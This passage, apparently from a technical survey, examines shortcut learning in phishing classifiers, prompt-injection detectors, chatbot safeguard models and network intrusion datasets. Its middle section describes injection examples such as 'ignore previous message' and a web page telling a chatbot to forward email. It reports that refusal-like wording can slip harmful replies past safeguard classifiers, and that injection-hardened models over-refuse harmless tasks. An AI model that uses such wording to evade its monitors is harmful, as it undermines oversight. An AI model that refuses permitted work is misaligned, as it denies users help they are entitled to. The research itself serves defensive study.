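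The crawl restored the missing paths, but it could not change how the researchers had chosen the legitimate sites. The most useful features came from outside services and included measures such as a page's search ranking. Phishing sites do tend to be obscure, but when many of the legitimate examples come from the 500 most popular domains, a measure of popularity partly reflects how those examples were chosen. By that measure, an honest small business's site would look more like the phishing examples.

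### The missing "www"

*PHISHREV+* (Sen, Ray and Chakrabarti, 2026) uses another feature of this kind. It adds hand-written rules that correct a trained classifier's false alarms. The rules change a phishing verdict to legitimate only if the page has descriptive tags in its code, its title does not contain the domain name, and its URL has no more than 63 characters and contains "www". A missing "www" therefore counts as evidence of phishing.

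Sen and colleagues based the rule on the training URLs that met the first two conditions, of which 313 were phishing and 1,845 were legitimate. Only 22.0% of the phishing URLs contained a single "www", compared with 75.1% of the legitimate ones. They attribute the gap to phishers often using numerical addresses or misleading subdomains.

The gap in their data may reflect the conventions of large, established websites as much as those of honest ones. Their dataset is almost certainly the one by Hannousse and Yahiouche, since it has the same 11,430 URLs and 87 features, and they cite the same accuracy of 96.61% for it. More than half of its legitimate URLs could therefore have come from the crawl of popular sites. The crawler took up to 12 links from each site, so the 1,845 legitimate URLs might represent as few as 154 sites. A site that uses "www" tends to use it in all its links, but the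 gap is too wide to be an accident even with so few sites.

Phishing URLs might also lack "www" because of where the sites are hosted. *PhreshPhish* reports that in August 2025 many of the most common domains in phishing URLs belonged to legitimate hosting services, such as Vercel and Blogspot, which give each customer a subdomain, usually without "www". Honest customers get the same kind of address, but a list of popular sites includes few of their sites. Treating a missing "www" as a sign of phishing could therefore be least reliable for the small sites that a classifier is already likely to flag by mistake.

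The tags have a similar problem. Sen and colleagues found them on 50.7% of legitimate pages in the training set and 10.0% of phishing pages. If they fetched fresh copies of the pages years after the original collection, a missing tag may only mean that someone had taken the phishing page down. Across four classifiers, the rules removed only five of the 202 false alarms in the test set, without causing the classifiers to miss any more phishing pages.

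### Dead pages and a dataset from real browsing

Pages that have disappeared are a serious source of artefacts. Hosting companies often remove a phishing page within hours, and a slow collector then saves an error message under the label "phishing". PhreshPhish searched two earlier datasets for page titles such as "404 Not Found".

| Dataset | Phishing pages with a faulty title | Benign pages with a faulty title |
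|---|---|---|
| Aljofey and others | 12,715 of 27,280 (47%) | 5,018 of 32,972 (15%) |
| Crawling2024 | 6,322 of 26,687 (24%) | 665 of 29,428 (2%) |

In Crawling2024, a rule that flagged every page with a faulty title would have 90% precision, although such pages can't steal anything. The team's own collector opened pages in a real browser within minutes of a report. The team then removed error pages automatically and inspected groups of similar pages by hand.

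They took most of the benign URLs from the anonymised browsing records of more than six million users of Webroot, a security product, instead of using lists of popular sites. These are complete addresses that people had visited, so a path or a slash no longer reveals the class. The team also searched for genuine pages of the 173 brands that phishers imitated most, and added about 1,000 of these pages to the test data. Without them, a bank's name alone could become a sign of phishing.

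The resulting dataset contains 616,993 pages, 250,002 of them phishing, collected between July 2024 and December 2025. All the test pages are newer than the training pages, and the team discarded any test pages that closely resembled a training page. They also made smaller test sets in which as few as 0.05% of pages are phishing, to imitate live use.

Their best model, a fine-tuned language model, had a precision of 97% at a recall of 90% when phishing made up 24% of the pages. When phishing made up 0.05% of the pages, its precision at the same recall was 9%, so about ten of every eleven alarms would be false. A drop of this size is mainly due to phishing being rarer and is not evidence of a shortcut.

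PhreshPhish still draws its phishing URLs from PhishTank and two other reporting services, and its benign URLs from browsing records and searches. Using the same browser to collect both classes removes differences that the collecting software might have caused, but not differences in how each source selects or writes its URLs. The test pages come from the same sources at a later date, so a pattern that a reporting service consistently left in its URLs could survive both the split by date and the removal of similar pages.

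## Do prompt-attack detectors and chatbot safeguards respond to intent or to wording?

Some security classifiers protect chatbots by flagging text. They include safeguard models such as WildGuard and injection detectors. Injection detectors look for prompt injections, such as a sentence on a web page that tells a chatbot to forward its user's email. These classifiers are separate from the chatbot, which developers can also fine-tune to refuse harmful requests or ignore injected instructions. Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *PIDS-Bench* that a prompt blocked by a separate detector never reaches the chatbot, whereas a user can sometimes recover from a chatbot's mistaken refusal by rephrasing.

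Developers write or generate much of the training data for these systems, often following a pattern. WildGuard's training data includes synthetic prompts. For classifiers that judge replies, developers often collect safe replies from models trained to refuse harmful requests and harmful replies from models without that training. Data for injection defences consists largely of explicit examples of attacks, such as "ignore previous message". Any of these patterns can identify an example's class as reliably as a company's name identifies the archive an email came from.

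### Questions and commands

In WildGuard's training data, harmful prompts tend to be commands, while safe prompts tend to be questions, such as "How do I crush the competition and come out on top?" This is why Tasawong and colleagues found the question mark, "What" and "How" among the tokens associated with the safe label. "Write", "Create" and "Generate" were associated with the harmful label, although most requests to write something are harmless.

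To test whether trained models use such words, the researchers randomly combined between 1 and 100 of the 100 words most strongly associated with the harmful label. The resulting lists were meaningless, such as "controversial target from against", so the researchers counted any flag as an error. WildGuard and another safeguard model, NemoGuard, generally flagged more of these lists as they got longer, compared with lists of random words. Some of the words do suggest harm, so not every flag is unreasonable, but the words associated with the harmful label also included "of" and "the".

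Wording associated with the safe label had the opposite effect. At worst, WildGuard missed 20 of 683 harmful prompts, compared with about 5 implied by its recall on the unaltered prompts, and NemoGuard missed 135, compared with about 40. The wording clearly influenced the verdicts, but both models still caught at least 80% of the harmful prompts.

The researchers then measured how often both sets of words occurred in six public benchmarks. The table compares these shares with WildGuard's performance.

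| Dataset | Safe prompts: safe / harmful words | Harmful prompts: safe / harmful words | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard training data | 33% / 17% | 10% / 34% | – | – |
| WildGuardTest | 18% / 28% | 11% / 35% | 85.1% | 92.6% |
| ORBench | 15% / 30% | 18% / 28% | 99.2% | 39.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7% / 26% | 7% / 25% | 95.8% | 58.2% |
| ToxicChat | 11% / 24% | 9% / 31% | 91.2% | 57.4% |
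| XSTest | 29% / 13% | 36% / 14% | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| JailbreakBench | 4% / 31% | 3% / 34% | 99.0% | 68.8% |

In every benchmark except XSTest, the safe prompts contain more words from the harmful list than from the safe list, the reverse of the training data. WildGuard's precision was highest on XSTest, where the safe prompts resemble those in training, and below 70% on four of the other five benchmarks. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the shift in keywords causes the false alarms.

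In the same table, WildGuard caught 91.5% of XSTest's harmful prompts, although these contain even more safe-listed words than the safe prompts do. A model that relied mainly on those words would have missed most of the harmful prompts, so this result is evidence against a simple keyword rule. Precision also depends on each benchmark's base rate and on how readily a model flags prompts. On ORBench, Llama Guard 3 had 72.5% precision but only 81.8% recall.

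### Harmless prompts with attack-like words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, introduced the NotInject benchmark to measure false alarms caused by particular words. They ranked words by frequency in benign prompts and in injection attacks, then selected those that ranked much higher in the attacks. GPT-4o mini and three people with security expertise removed words that had little to do with attacks, which left 113. GPT-4o mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, 113 each with one, two and three of these words, and people checked them.

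Over-defence is a false alarm on a harmless prompt that contains words common in attacks. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged a question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code, and gave very high attention to the word "ignore". A detector's benchmark score is the share of the 339 harmless prompts that it lets through.

| System | NotInject prompts passed | Other benign prompts passed | Attacks caught |
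|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a detector | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

ProtectAI v2 shows the clearest sign of a shortcut, because it let through only 57% of the benign prompts with attack-like words but 86% of other benign prompts. Prompt Guard, Meta's detector, let through just three of the 339 benign prompts with attack-like words, but it also flagged most other benign prompts, so the words explain only part of its failure. Li and Liu trained their own detector, InjecGuard, partly on harmless prompts containing words that had misled an earlier version.

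Li and Liu compare ProtectAI v2's 57% on NotInject with the 50% expected from random guessing. This is a poor baseline, because all the prompts are benign and a detector that flags nothing would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 came close to that score but caught only 28% of attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a detector that only searches for fixed text patterns flagged just three NotInject prompts but caught only one of 60 attacks in another collection. This detector can't recognise intent, and it did well on NotInject because the patterns it looks for rarely occur there.

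Newer systems tend to score higher on NotInject. In *CourtGuard* (2025), all four detectors built by prompting the small language models Llama and Phi let through more than 90% of the prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that the share flagged by Granite, another safeguard model, rose from 1.8% with one attack-like word to 10.6% with three. WildGuard's share rose from 0.9% to 2.7%, a difference of two prompts. Several of these scores come from models that screen for harmful content in general, so a low false positive rate on NotInject does not show that they can recognise injections, as with Llama Guard 3.

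### Changing one word at a time

A prompt written around the word "override" may differ from ordinary prompts in other ways as well. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe a matched design that would separate the word from its surroundings. It compares a benign prompt x with two altered copies, one containing a trigger word t that is common in attacks and the other a neutral technical term r. If the trigger word itself causes refusals, then

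P(reject | x with t) ≫ P(reject | x) ≈ P(reject | x with r)

The results they report come from a looser comparison between NotInject's 113 prompts with three attack-like words and a different collection of benign prompts. They state that the neutral words had no such effect, but give no figures for them. For the separate detectors, they also removed the attack-like words from the 113 prompts and reran the test. The table shows the share of prompts each detector flagged.

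| Detector | Other benign prompts | Three attack-like words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are better evidence because they compare versions of the same prompts. Removing the words cut ProtectAI v2's false alarms by 30 percentage points, so it probably relied on them heavily. Lakera Guard's false alarms fell by only 11 points, compared with the 49-point difference between its first two columns, so something else about these prompts apparently triggered most of its alarms. Deleting words can also leave a broken sentence, which might itself affect a detector.

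Lakera Guard flagged 42 of all 339 NotInject prompts in Li and Liu's earlier test, but here it flagged about 66 of the 113 prompts that contain three trigger words. These results are hard to reconcile. The service may have changed between the tests, or the two teams may have used different settings.

### Models trained to resist injections

Li and colleagues also tested two ways of fine-tuning a chatbot to resist prompt injection. StruQ separates trusted instructions from untrusted data in the prompt and trains the model to prioritize the trusted instructions. SecAlign trains the model to prefer safe responses over responses that carry out an attack.

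Attack-like words had less effect on Llama 3 and Mistral than on ProtectAI v2. Llama 3 wrongly flagged 8 of the 113 prompts as attacks (7.1%) before fine-tuning, 14 (12.4%) after StruQ and 18 (15.9%) after SecAlign. Mistral flagged 3 before fine-tuning and none after SecAlign. The researchers asked the models to classify the prompts, so these results don't directly measure how often the models would refuse such requests in normal use.

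The position of a request had a much larger effect. The researchers asked each model to answer two unrelated multiple-choice questions in one prompt, both taken from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. The table shows how often each model failed to give a recognisable answer, which the researchers counted as a refusal.

| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% |
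| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Injected instructions usually come after the user's request, so a model can learn to distrust whatever comes later. When given prompts with two questions, neither containing an attack, Llama 3 answered only 5% of the second questions correctly after training with StruQ, a defense against prompt injection. The refusal count includes empty and unusable answers, so the model may not have explicitly declined each time.

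Adding a second question could account for some of the rise from 4% to 90%, because the figures for the original models come from questions asked one at a time. Comparing the first and second questions within each fine-tuned model avoids this problem. In a further test with five questions per prompt, the original Mistral model kept responding throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

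In the Llama prompts, the second question was in a field labelled "input", which these defences use for untrusted data. A model trained to ignore instructions in that field was partly doing what its developers intended, even though the system message told it to answer both questions. In the Mistral prompts, both questions were in the same field and the effect was similar, so the label can't be the whole explanation.

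### Attack-like words in technical documents

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested the same two defences on 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation that all contained words such as "ignore", "override" or "bypass". About half covered general topics, such as changing a timeout setting, and the rest covered security topics, such as turning off certificate checks on a developer's own machine.

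| Model | Refusals, general topics | Refusals, security topics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 21 of 30 (70%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 1 of 30 (3%) | 14 of 31 (45%) |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 2 of 30 (7%) | 20 of 31 (65%) |

StruQ made Llama 3 refuse regardless of topic, while the SecAlign models mostly refused when an attack-like word appeared in a discussion of security. Consistent with this, Mistral with SecAlign flagged none of the 113 NotInject prompts, which mainly cover everyday, technical and creative subjects. A test that uses trigger words only in ordinary contexts could therefore miss a shortcut that depends on both the word and the topic.

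Li and Zhao selected examples that an undefended model completed and a defended one refused, so the percentages do not estimate how often these models would refuse harmless documents in practice. The difference between topics is more informative, though the selection may have affected it too.

How the researchers chose the attacks also weakens their finding that the defences made Llama 3 worse at resisting them. The model refused 83% of attacks without a defence, 37% with StruQ and 27% with SecAlign. But the researchers had picked 160 of the 289 attacks because an undefended model refused them and a defended one did not, which could by itself produce a drop of this size. They attribute the failures to attacks that avoid familiar wording. However, explicit attempts to override instructions also got past the two defences 68% and 75% of the time, so unfamiliar wording cannot be the only reason.

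Fine-tuning can also do damage that has little to do with attack-like words. Li and Zhao gave the models 97 harmless tasks that required tools, such as finding a file. At the first step, before any outside text had arrived, the original Llama 3 failed on 3% of tasks, while the SecAlign version refused 47% and the StruQ version gave unusable commands on 69%. The StruQ failures look more like a lost ability to follow the required format than a response to suspicious wording. The StruQ version recovered on many of these tasks when it could try again and eventually completed 80% of all tasks, compared with 87% for the original model.

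### When a refusal makes a reply look safe

A classifier that screens replies should judge whether a reply contains harmful content, even if part of it sounds like a refusal. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that common training data includes almost no examples that would teach a classifier to distinguish refusal wording from harmless content. In WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled safe. In GR-Train, another widely used dataset, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) are labeled harmful.

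These labels may all be correct. The problem comes from how the developers obtained the replies. A model trained to refuse seldom refuses and provides harmful content in the same reply, so the datasets have few or no counterexamples. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory predicts the strongest shortcuts under this condition.

The researchers added refusal-like language to harmful replies without changing the harmful content, and added neutral sentences as a control. The table gives the share of all 282 harmful replies in one test set that were correctly judged harmful at first but judged safe with at least one of three additions.

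| Safeguard model | Training data | Refusal-like additions | Neutral additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard had detected only 67.4% of the unaltered harmful replies, so refusal-like language reversed more than half of its correct classifications. The neutral sentences had almost no effect, which rules out added text in general as the cause.

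The Aegis2 dataset includes 5,200 synthetic safe replies that explain risks or offer alternatives as well as refusing outright. This variety may have taught the Nemotron models to recognise safe replies by more than refusal language, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models also differ in other ways. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers have not published what their training data contains, had the same weakness to varying degrees. Within each family tested at two sizes, the smaller model was generally more vulnerable.

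The shortcut seems to depend more on the idea of refusing than on any particular word. One fragment of an added sentence did not express a refusal by itself, and it changed none of WildGuard's verdicts. WildGuard also predicts separately whether a reply is a refusal. In 38% of the cases where its verdict changed from harmful to safe, that prediction did not change to refusal, so the added language could affect the harm verdict without making WildGuard classify the reply as a refusal.

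Feng and colleagues also switched off a small share of each model's internal components, which they had linked to the shortcut. Across seven models, the average share of reversed verdicts on the same test set fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The five models that also predict refusals recognised them nearly as well as before, so the shortcut is at least partly separable from that ability.

### Harmless text from unfamiliar sources

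A detector can also raise false alarms because harmless text comes from an unfamiliar source. Shire and Kim trained detectors on attacks and on benign prompts from general instruction collections, which GPT-4o mini had paraphrased. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on test data from the same sources but flagged about a third of 872 harmless prompts on security-related topics from public collections. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while limiting false alarms on these prompts to 10%.

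At their most favourable thresholds, two fine-tuned language models still wrongly flagged 22.6% and 27.7% of these prompts on average. Logistic regression, using only the frequencies of words and word pairs, flagged 24.1%. The language models can in principle use much more of a sentence's meaning, but this ability gave them little advantage here. Shire and Kim found that injection-like structure was the main cause of the false alarms, and that the collection a prompt came from had a smaller, separate effect.

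For chatbots that use tools, the relevant benign text includes database records, search results and confirmation messages. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran the correct tool calls for the tasks in two benchmarks without inserting any attacks, so all the output was harmless. On AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks, the share of outputs flagged ranged from 0% to 78.5% across 15 detectors. PIGuard, which gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input in the study, flagged 29.5%, enough to interrupt 60% of the tasks. It scored a message saying only that a password had been updated as almost certainly an attack.

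InjecGuard had let through 87% of the NotInject prompts, so training that reduced false alarms from attack-like words did not prevent false alarms on this unfamiliar kind of text. ProtectAI v2 also depended on format. It flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of those from the other benchmark, τ-bench.

Liu also set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of benign inputs, then measured what share of attacks it caught. PIGuard caught 95.1% on BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code questions, but 2.1% on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. A study described later tests for this kind of dependence on training data more systematically by leaving out each of 18 datasets in turn.

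Training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard detect it inside tool outputs. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu inserted into τ-bench's tool outputs, but only as short, standalone prompts. It detected 52.1% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters more than whether they contain the same attacks.

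Whether an instruction is an attack can depend on what the user asked for, but most of these detectors aren't given the user's request. Liu therefore gave two general-purpose language models the request along with each tool output, and asked them whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something else. The models detected 55% and 57% of AgentDojo's attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The best dedicated detector, which its developers had trained on similar tool outputs, detected 82% without the request.

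## Which shortcuts have been found in network intrusion data?

Network intrusion detectors look for attacks in the traffic between computers. Recording software saves this traffic as packets in a file called a capture. Another program then groups the packets into flows and calculates figures for each flow, such as its duration and how many bytes were sent each way. A detector can classify single packets or whole flows.

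Real network captures can contain passwords and private email, so organisations rarely publish them in full. Researchers usually build a testbed instead, a small private network on which scripts imitate ordinary users and the researchers launch attacks at planned times. They can label the traffic easily because they know which machine attacked and when, but a classifier may then be able to predict the label from the machine and the time.

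The time-to-live (TTL) field in a packet's header can reveal which machine sent it. This one-byte number limits how many more hops the packet can make between routers. The sending computer sets it to a standard value, often 64, 128 or 255, and each router subtracts one. In a small testbed, packets from one machine to another tend to arrive with the same TTL. If only the attacking machine's packets arrive with a TTL of 126, a detector can use that value just as an email filter can use "monkey.org".

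### The 1999 DARPA data

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built an early and influential benchmark with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes a testbed that imitated a small government site. It produced three weeks of training data and two weeks of test data, with more than 200 attacks of 58 types.

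Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, looked for traces of the simulation that produced the data. One of their own detectors had caught many attacks because the hostile packets had a TTL one lower than the background traffic. They believed the TTLs differed because the attacks and the background traffic came from different physical machines, even when the packets carried the same source address. One extra router on the attacks' path would lower the TTL by one.

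Packets from seven unrelated types of attack had a TTL of 253 or 126, values that never occurred in the attack-free training traffic. The training traffic contained only 9 of the 256 possible TTL values, while traffic from a university server contained 177.

To test how well a detector could do with such traces, they wrote one that "could not possibly work". It read a single byte of each packet that opened a connection and raised an alarm if that byte's value had not appeared in the training traffic. The table shows how many of 177 attacks it caught and how many false alarms it raised, depending on which byte it read.

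| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks caught / false alarms | Mixed with real traffic: attacks caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Source address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Source address, fourth byte | 71 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
| Source address, first byte | 64 / 41 | 4 / 0 |
| TTL | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| TCP window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |

A detector that used only the third byte of the source address caught 45% of the attacks. The four best entries in the original evaluation had caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect.

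For the last column, Mahoney and Chan mixed about 126,000 connection requests from the university server with 154,000 simulated ones. They didn't change the attacks, but unfamiliar addresses no longer stood out, because new visitors are normal on a public server. Only 29 outside addresses had contacted the simulated network in the attack-free weeks, compared with 24,924 on the real server. The four attacks that the first-byte version still caught were all of one type, which forges source addresses from an unassigned range, so the strange address is part of the attack.

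This anomaly detector was trained without labelled attacks and learned only what normal traffic looks like. The artefact worked because the simulated background was so uniform that traffic from a different machine looked abnormal, not because training linked a value to the attack label.

The researchers also tested five full detection systems. One of them, LERAD, detected 87 attacks in the simulated traffic and 30 in the mixed traffic, at 100 false alarms in each case. The researchers counted a detection as legitimate if the system had reacted to something the attack really involves. They judged 56% of the detections in the simulated traffic legitimate, and 83% of those in the mixed traffic.

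The number of legitimate detections also fell, from 49 to 25, so mixing in real traffic hid some useful evidence along with the artefacts. Mahoney and Chan admit that their criteria for legitimacy were somewhat subjective. Their real traffic came from one server, about three years after the simulation, and included some attacks, which may have taught the detectors to treat hostile values as normal. The TTL finding is more reliable because it comes from the simulated data alone.

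### Errors in CICIDS2017

CICIDS2017 is a more recent testbed dataset and one of the most widely used. Its creators used CICFlowMeter to turn the captures into flows. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the dataset and corrected CICFlowMeter in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*.

In TCP, each side normally sends a packet marked FIN when it has finished sending. The corrected program no longer ends a flow after a single FIN packet, according to the notes that Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen published with it. The old version would have counted any packets after the first FIN as a separate flow. If those packets came from an attack, that flow could carry the attack label while containing only the last few packets of the connection. A classifier could then learn that very short flows of this shape are attacks, even though the software produced the shape.

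Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, report that earlier audits of intrusion datasets found labels based on attackers' addresses and recording times. A model that receives these two fields can learn the labelling rule, as with the blocklisted email senders earlier.

Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the examination to a related dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS-2018. A separate audit, *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset*, found flaws in the labelling and packet capture, and reports that they significantly affect detection performance. Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, reprocessed the original captures with their own tools to make a new dataset, LYCOS-IDS2017, and measured how well machine-learning classifiers performed on both versions.

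A detector's score can change after such corrections even if it learned no shortcut. Wrong labels in a test set can lower a good detector's score, because some of its correct answers are counted as mistakes. They can also raise a bad detector's score if the training labels contain the same errors.

Intrusion data can also lack variety, which correct labels would not fix. *Pillars of Sand*, by Engelen, Flood and colleagues, reports errors in how researchers process traffic, simulate attacks and label the results, as well as so little variation that detection is often trivial. *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection*, by Yan, Lang and Li (2026), gives an example from the botnet traffic in CICIDS2017. A search for three consecutive packets of 60, 182 and 60 bytes finds 88.57% of that traffic with a precision of 93.34%. The pattern may be this botnet's real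 behavior, but one lost packet would break it.

### An audit of CyberFlowIoT-GICAP

CyberFlowIoT-GICAP is a recent dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices. Roy and Minu's audit covers all 3,617,388 of its flows, of which 741,907 (20.5%) are attacks. The dataset's creators made 126 captures of seven types of attack. Most of these captures also contain benign traffic, and the creators recorded 849,395 more benign flows separately.

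Excluding ARP spoofing, 99.5% of the attack flows came from a single machine. In ARP spoofing, an attacker tricks other devices into sending their traffic through the attacker's computer, so the flows carry many different addresses. The creators recorded the separate benign traffic first, then the seven types of attack one after another, without overlap. A classifier could therefore use either the address or the time as a shortcut.

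Roy and Minu sorted 81 features into groups and trained models on four combinations:

- **All 75 features except timestamps:** 55 measures of behaviour, such as packet sizes and the gaps between packets, plus 12 application and protocol fields, two port numbers and six host identifiers, such as network addresses.
- **No host identifiers:** the remaining 69 features.
- **Behaviour only:** the 55 measures of behaviour.
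- **Behaviour and time:** the 55 measures plus six timestamps, 61 features in all.

They compared LightGBM, a random forest, a neural network and a linear classifier. LightGBM builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, while a random forest averages many independently built trees. For each type of attack, the researchers used 80% of the captures for training and the other 20% for testing, so no capture was in both sets. They repeated this with three random splits. The table gives the average F1 over the attack and benign classes, as a percentage, with the standard deviation across the three splits.

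| Model | All 75 features | No host identifiers | Behaviour only | Behaviour and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 88.36 ± 6.42 | 88.07 ± 6.50 | 92.58 ± 8.18 | 99.28 ± 0.42 |
| Random forest | 89.11 ± 6.49 | 89.09 ± 6.48 | 92.59 ± 8.18 | 97.37 ± 1.17 |
| Neural network | 88.66 ± 6.42 | 88.65 ± 6.43 | 92.55 ± 8.18 | 84.07 ± 13.03 |
| Linear classifier | 89.86 ± 6.42 | 89.33 ± 6.45 | 90.62 ± 7.00 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |

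**Addresses and ports.** Removing the host identifiers barely changed any score, but the original models may still have relied on them. The attacking machine had the same address in the training and test captures, so relying on that address would not have lowered a model's test score. After retraining without the address, a model could get much the same result from other features. Measuring how much the original models depended on it would require attacks from a different machine, and Roy and Minu acknowledge that they could not test this.

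Dropping the port and protocol fields as well raised LightGBM's average by about 4.5 points. Roy and Minu conclude that these fields make models overfit to the testbed. That is plausible, but the standard deviation is almost twice the gain and there were only three splits. Three models have the same standard deviation of 8.18, so most of the variation probably came from which captures were in the test set. The gain in each split would be better evidence than the averages, since every feature set used the same three splits.

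Adding timestamps raised LightGBM's score from 92.58% to 99.28% but did not improve the linear classifier's. LightGBM's decision trees can select flows that began between two times, which isolates one recording period, and then apply a rule about packet sizes that holds only within that period.

A linear classifier multiplies each timestamp by a fixed weight and adds the result to its score, so later times always push the score in the same direction. This means the classifier cannot single out a period in the middle. A later time was also a poor guide to the class in this dataset, where attacks made up 62% of the flows in the early denial-of-service captures but only 0.15% in the captures of the last attack type.

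Most of LightGBM's improvement came from ARP spoofing. It caught 35.66% of ARP spoofing flows without timestamps and 99.50% with them. These flows look much like ordinary traffic because they largely consist of ordinary traffic that has been rerouted. About 86% of the flows in the ARP spoofing captures were attacks, so a model that recognised the recording period could be right most of the time by labelling every flow in it an attack.

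Keeping each capture on one side of the train-test split did not expose this shortcut, because the test captures of ARP spoofing came from the same period as the training captures and the dates still predicted the class. Exposing it would require testing on attacks and benign traffic from a new period.

With timestamps, the neural network's average recall on denial-of-service attacks fell from 99.89% to 72.52%, and the standard deviation across three runs was 47.57. These figures are possible only if two runs caught almost every attack and one caught about 18%. The extra features therefore seem to have made training unreliable, rather than making the network slightly worse each time.

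The overall scores hide large differences between attacks. The table shows recall for two of the models using only the 55 measures of behaviour.

| Attack | Attack flows in dataset | LightGBM | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 593,576 | 99.94% | 94.01% |
| ARP spoofing | 61,042 | 35.66% | 35.48% |
| Network scanning | 51,155 | 99.92% | 91.91% |
| SQL injection | 33,814 | 99.97% | 99.77% |
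| DNS beaconing | 1,611 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| MQTT injection | 486 | 88.56% | 45.90% |
| Password guessing | 223 | 92.75% | 28.82% |

Floods and scans involve unusual volumes or rates of traffic, so a model can plausibly detect them without information about the sender. But each test used the same tools and testbed as the training data, so high recall does not guarantee that a model would detect a slower flood or a scan from a different program.

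In DNS beaconing, an infected device contacts its controller through domain name lookups. Three of the four models detected 27.78% of these flows when given all 75 features, but none detected any when given only the behavioural ones. Each beaconing flow is a lookup of ordinary size and duration, among more than a million benign flows in the same captures. The lookups are suspicious because they repeat regularly, which a model that classifies one flow at a time can't detect. Roy and Minu suggest combining information from many flows, but they did not test this.

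They attribute the earlier 27.78% to models memorising the attacker's address. The evidence is incomplete, because the behaviour-only set also leaves out ports and protocol fields, and they do not report DNS recall with only the host identifiers removed. The 99.5% figure is also not enough to establish that the beaconing came from the main attacking machine, because 3,436 attack flows outside ARP spoofing came from other addresses, more than twice the number of beaconing flows.

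The recall figure may also rest on very little data. Three splits with recalls of 25%, 25% and 33.3% would produce its mean of 27.78 and standard deviation of 4.81. These simple fractions suggest the test sets contained only a few beaconing flows, or the models caught all the beaconing in some captures and none in others.

**Random splitting.** Roy and Minu also trained LightGBM on a random 80% of flows, ignoring which capture each came from.

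| Features | Attack recall, captures kept whole | Attack recall, random split | Average F1, captures kept whole | Average F1, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 80.60% | 93.49% | 88.36% | 87.99% |
| No host identifiers | 79.65% | 93.65% | 88.07% | 88.00% |
| Behaviour only | 89.25% | 94.45% | 92.58% | 88.65% |
| Behaviour and time | 99.86% | 99.42% | 99.28% | 99.57% |

Random splitting raised attack recall by up to 14 points, but it also increased false alarms, so the average F1 rose only with timestamps, and then by a fraction of a point. With behavioural features alone, precision fell from 86.78% to 73.44%.

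The researchers attribute the higher recall to leakage, meaning that flows from the same capture were in both the training and test sets. But a random split also changes the mix of attacks in the test set, and for the behaviour-only model this change is enough to explain the whole increase. Weighting each attack's recall in the earlier table by its share of the full dataset gives 94.4%, almost exactly the 94.45% from the random split. The test sets made of whole captures must have contained relatively more of the attacks the model misses, mainly ARP spoofing.

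Leakage could still explain part of the 14-point rise, which occurred with a different feature set. Roy and Minu do not report recall for each attack with that set, so the same calculation isn't possible.

### Hidden identifiers in encrypted traffic

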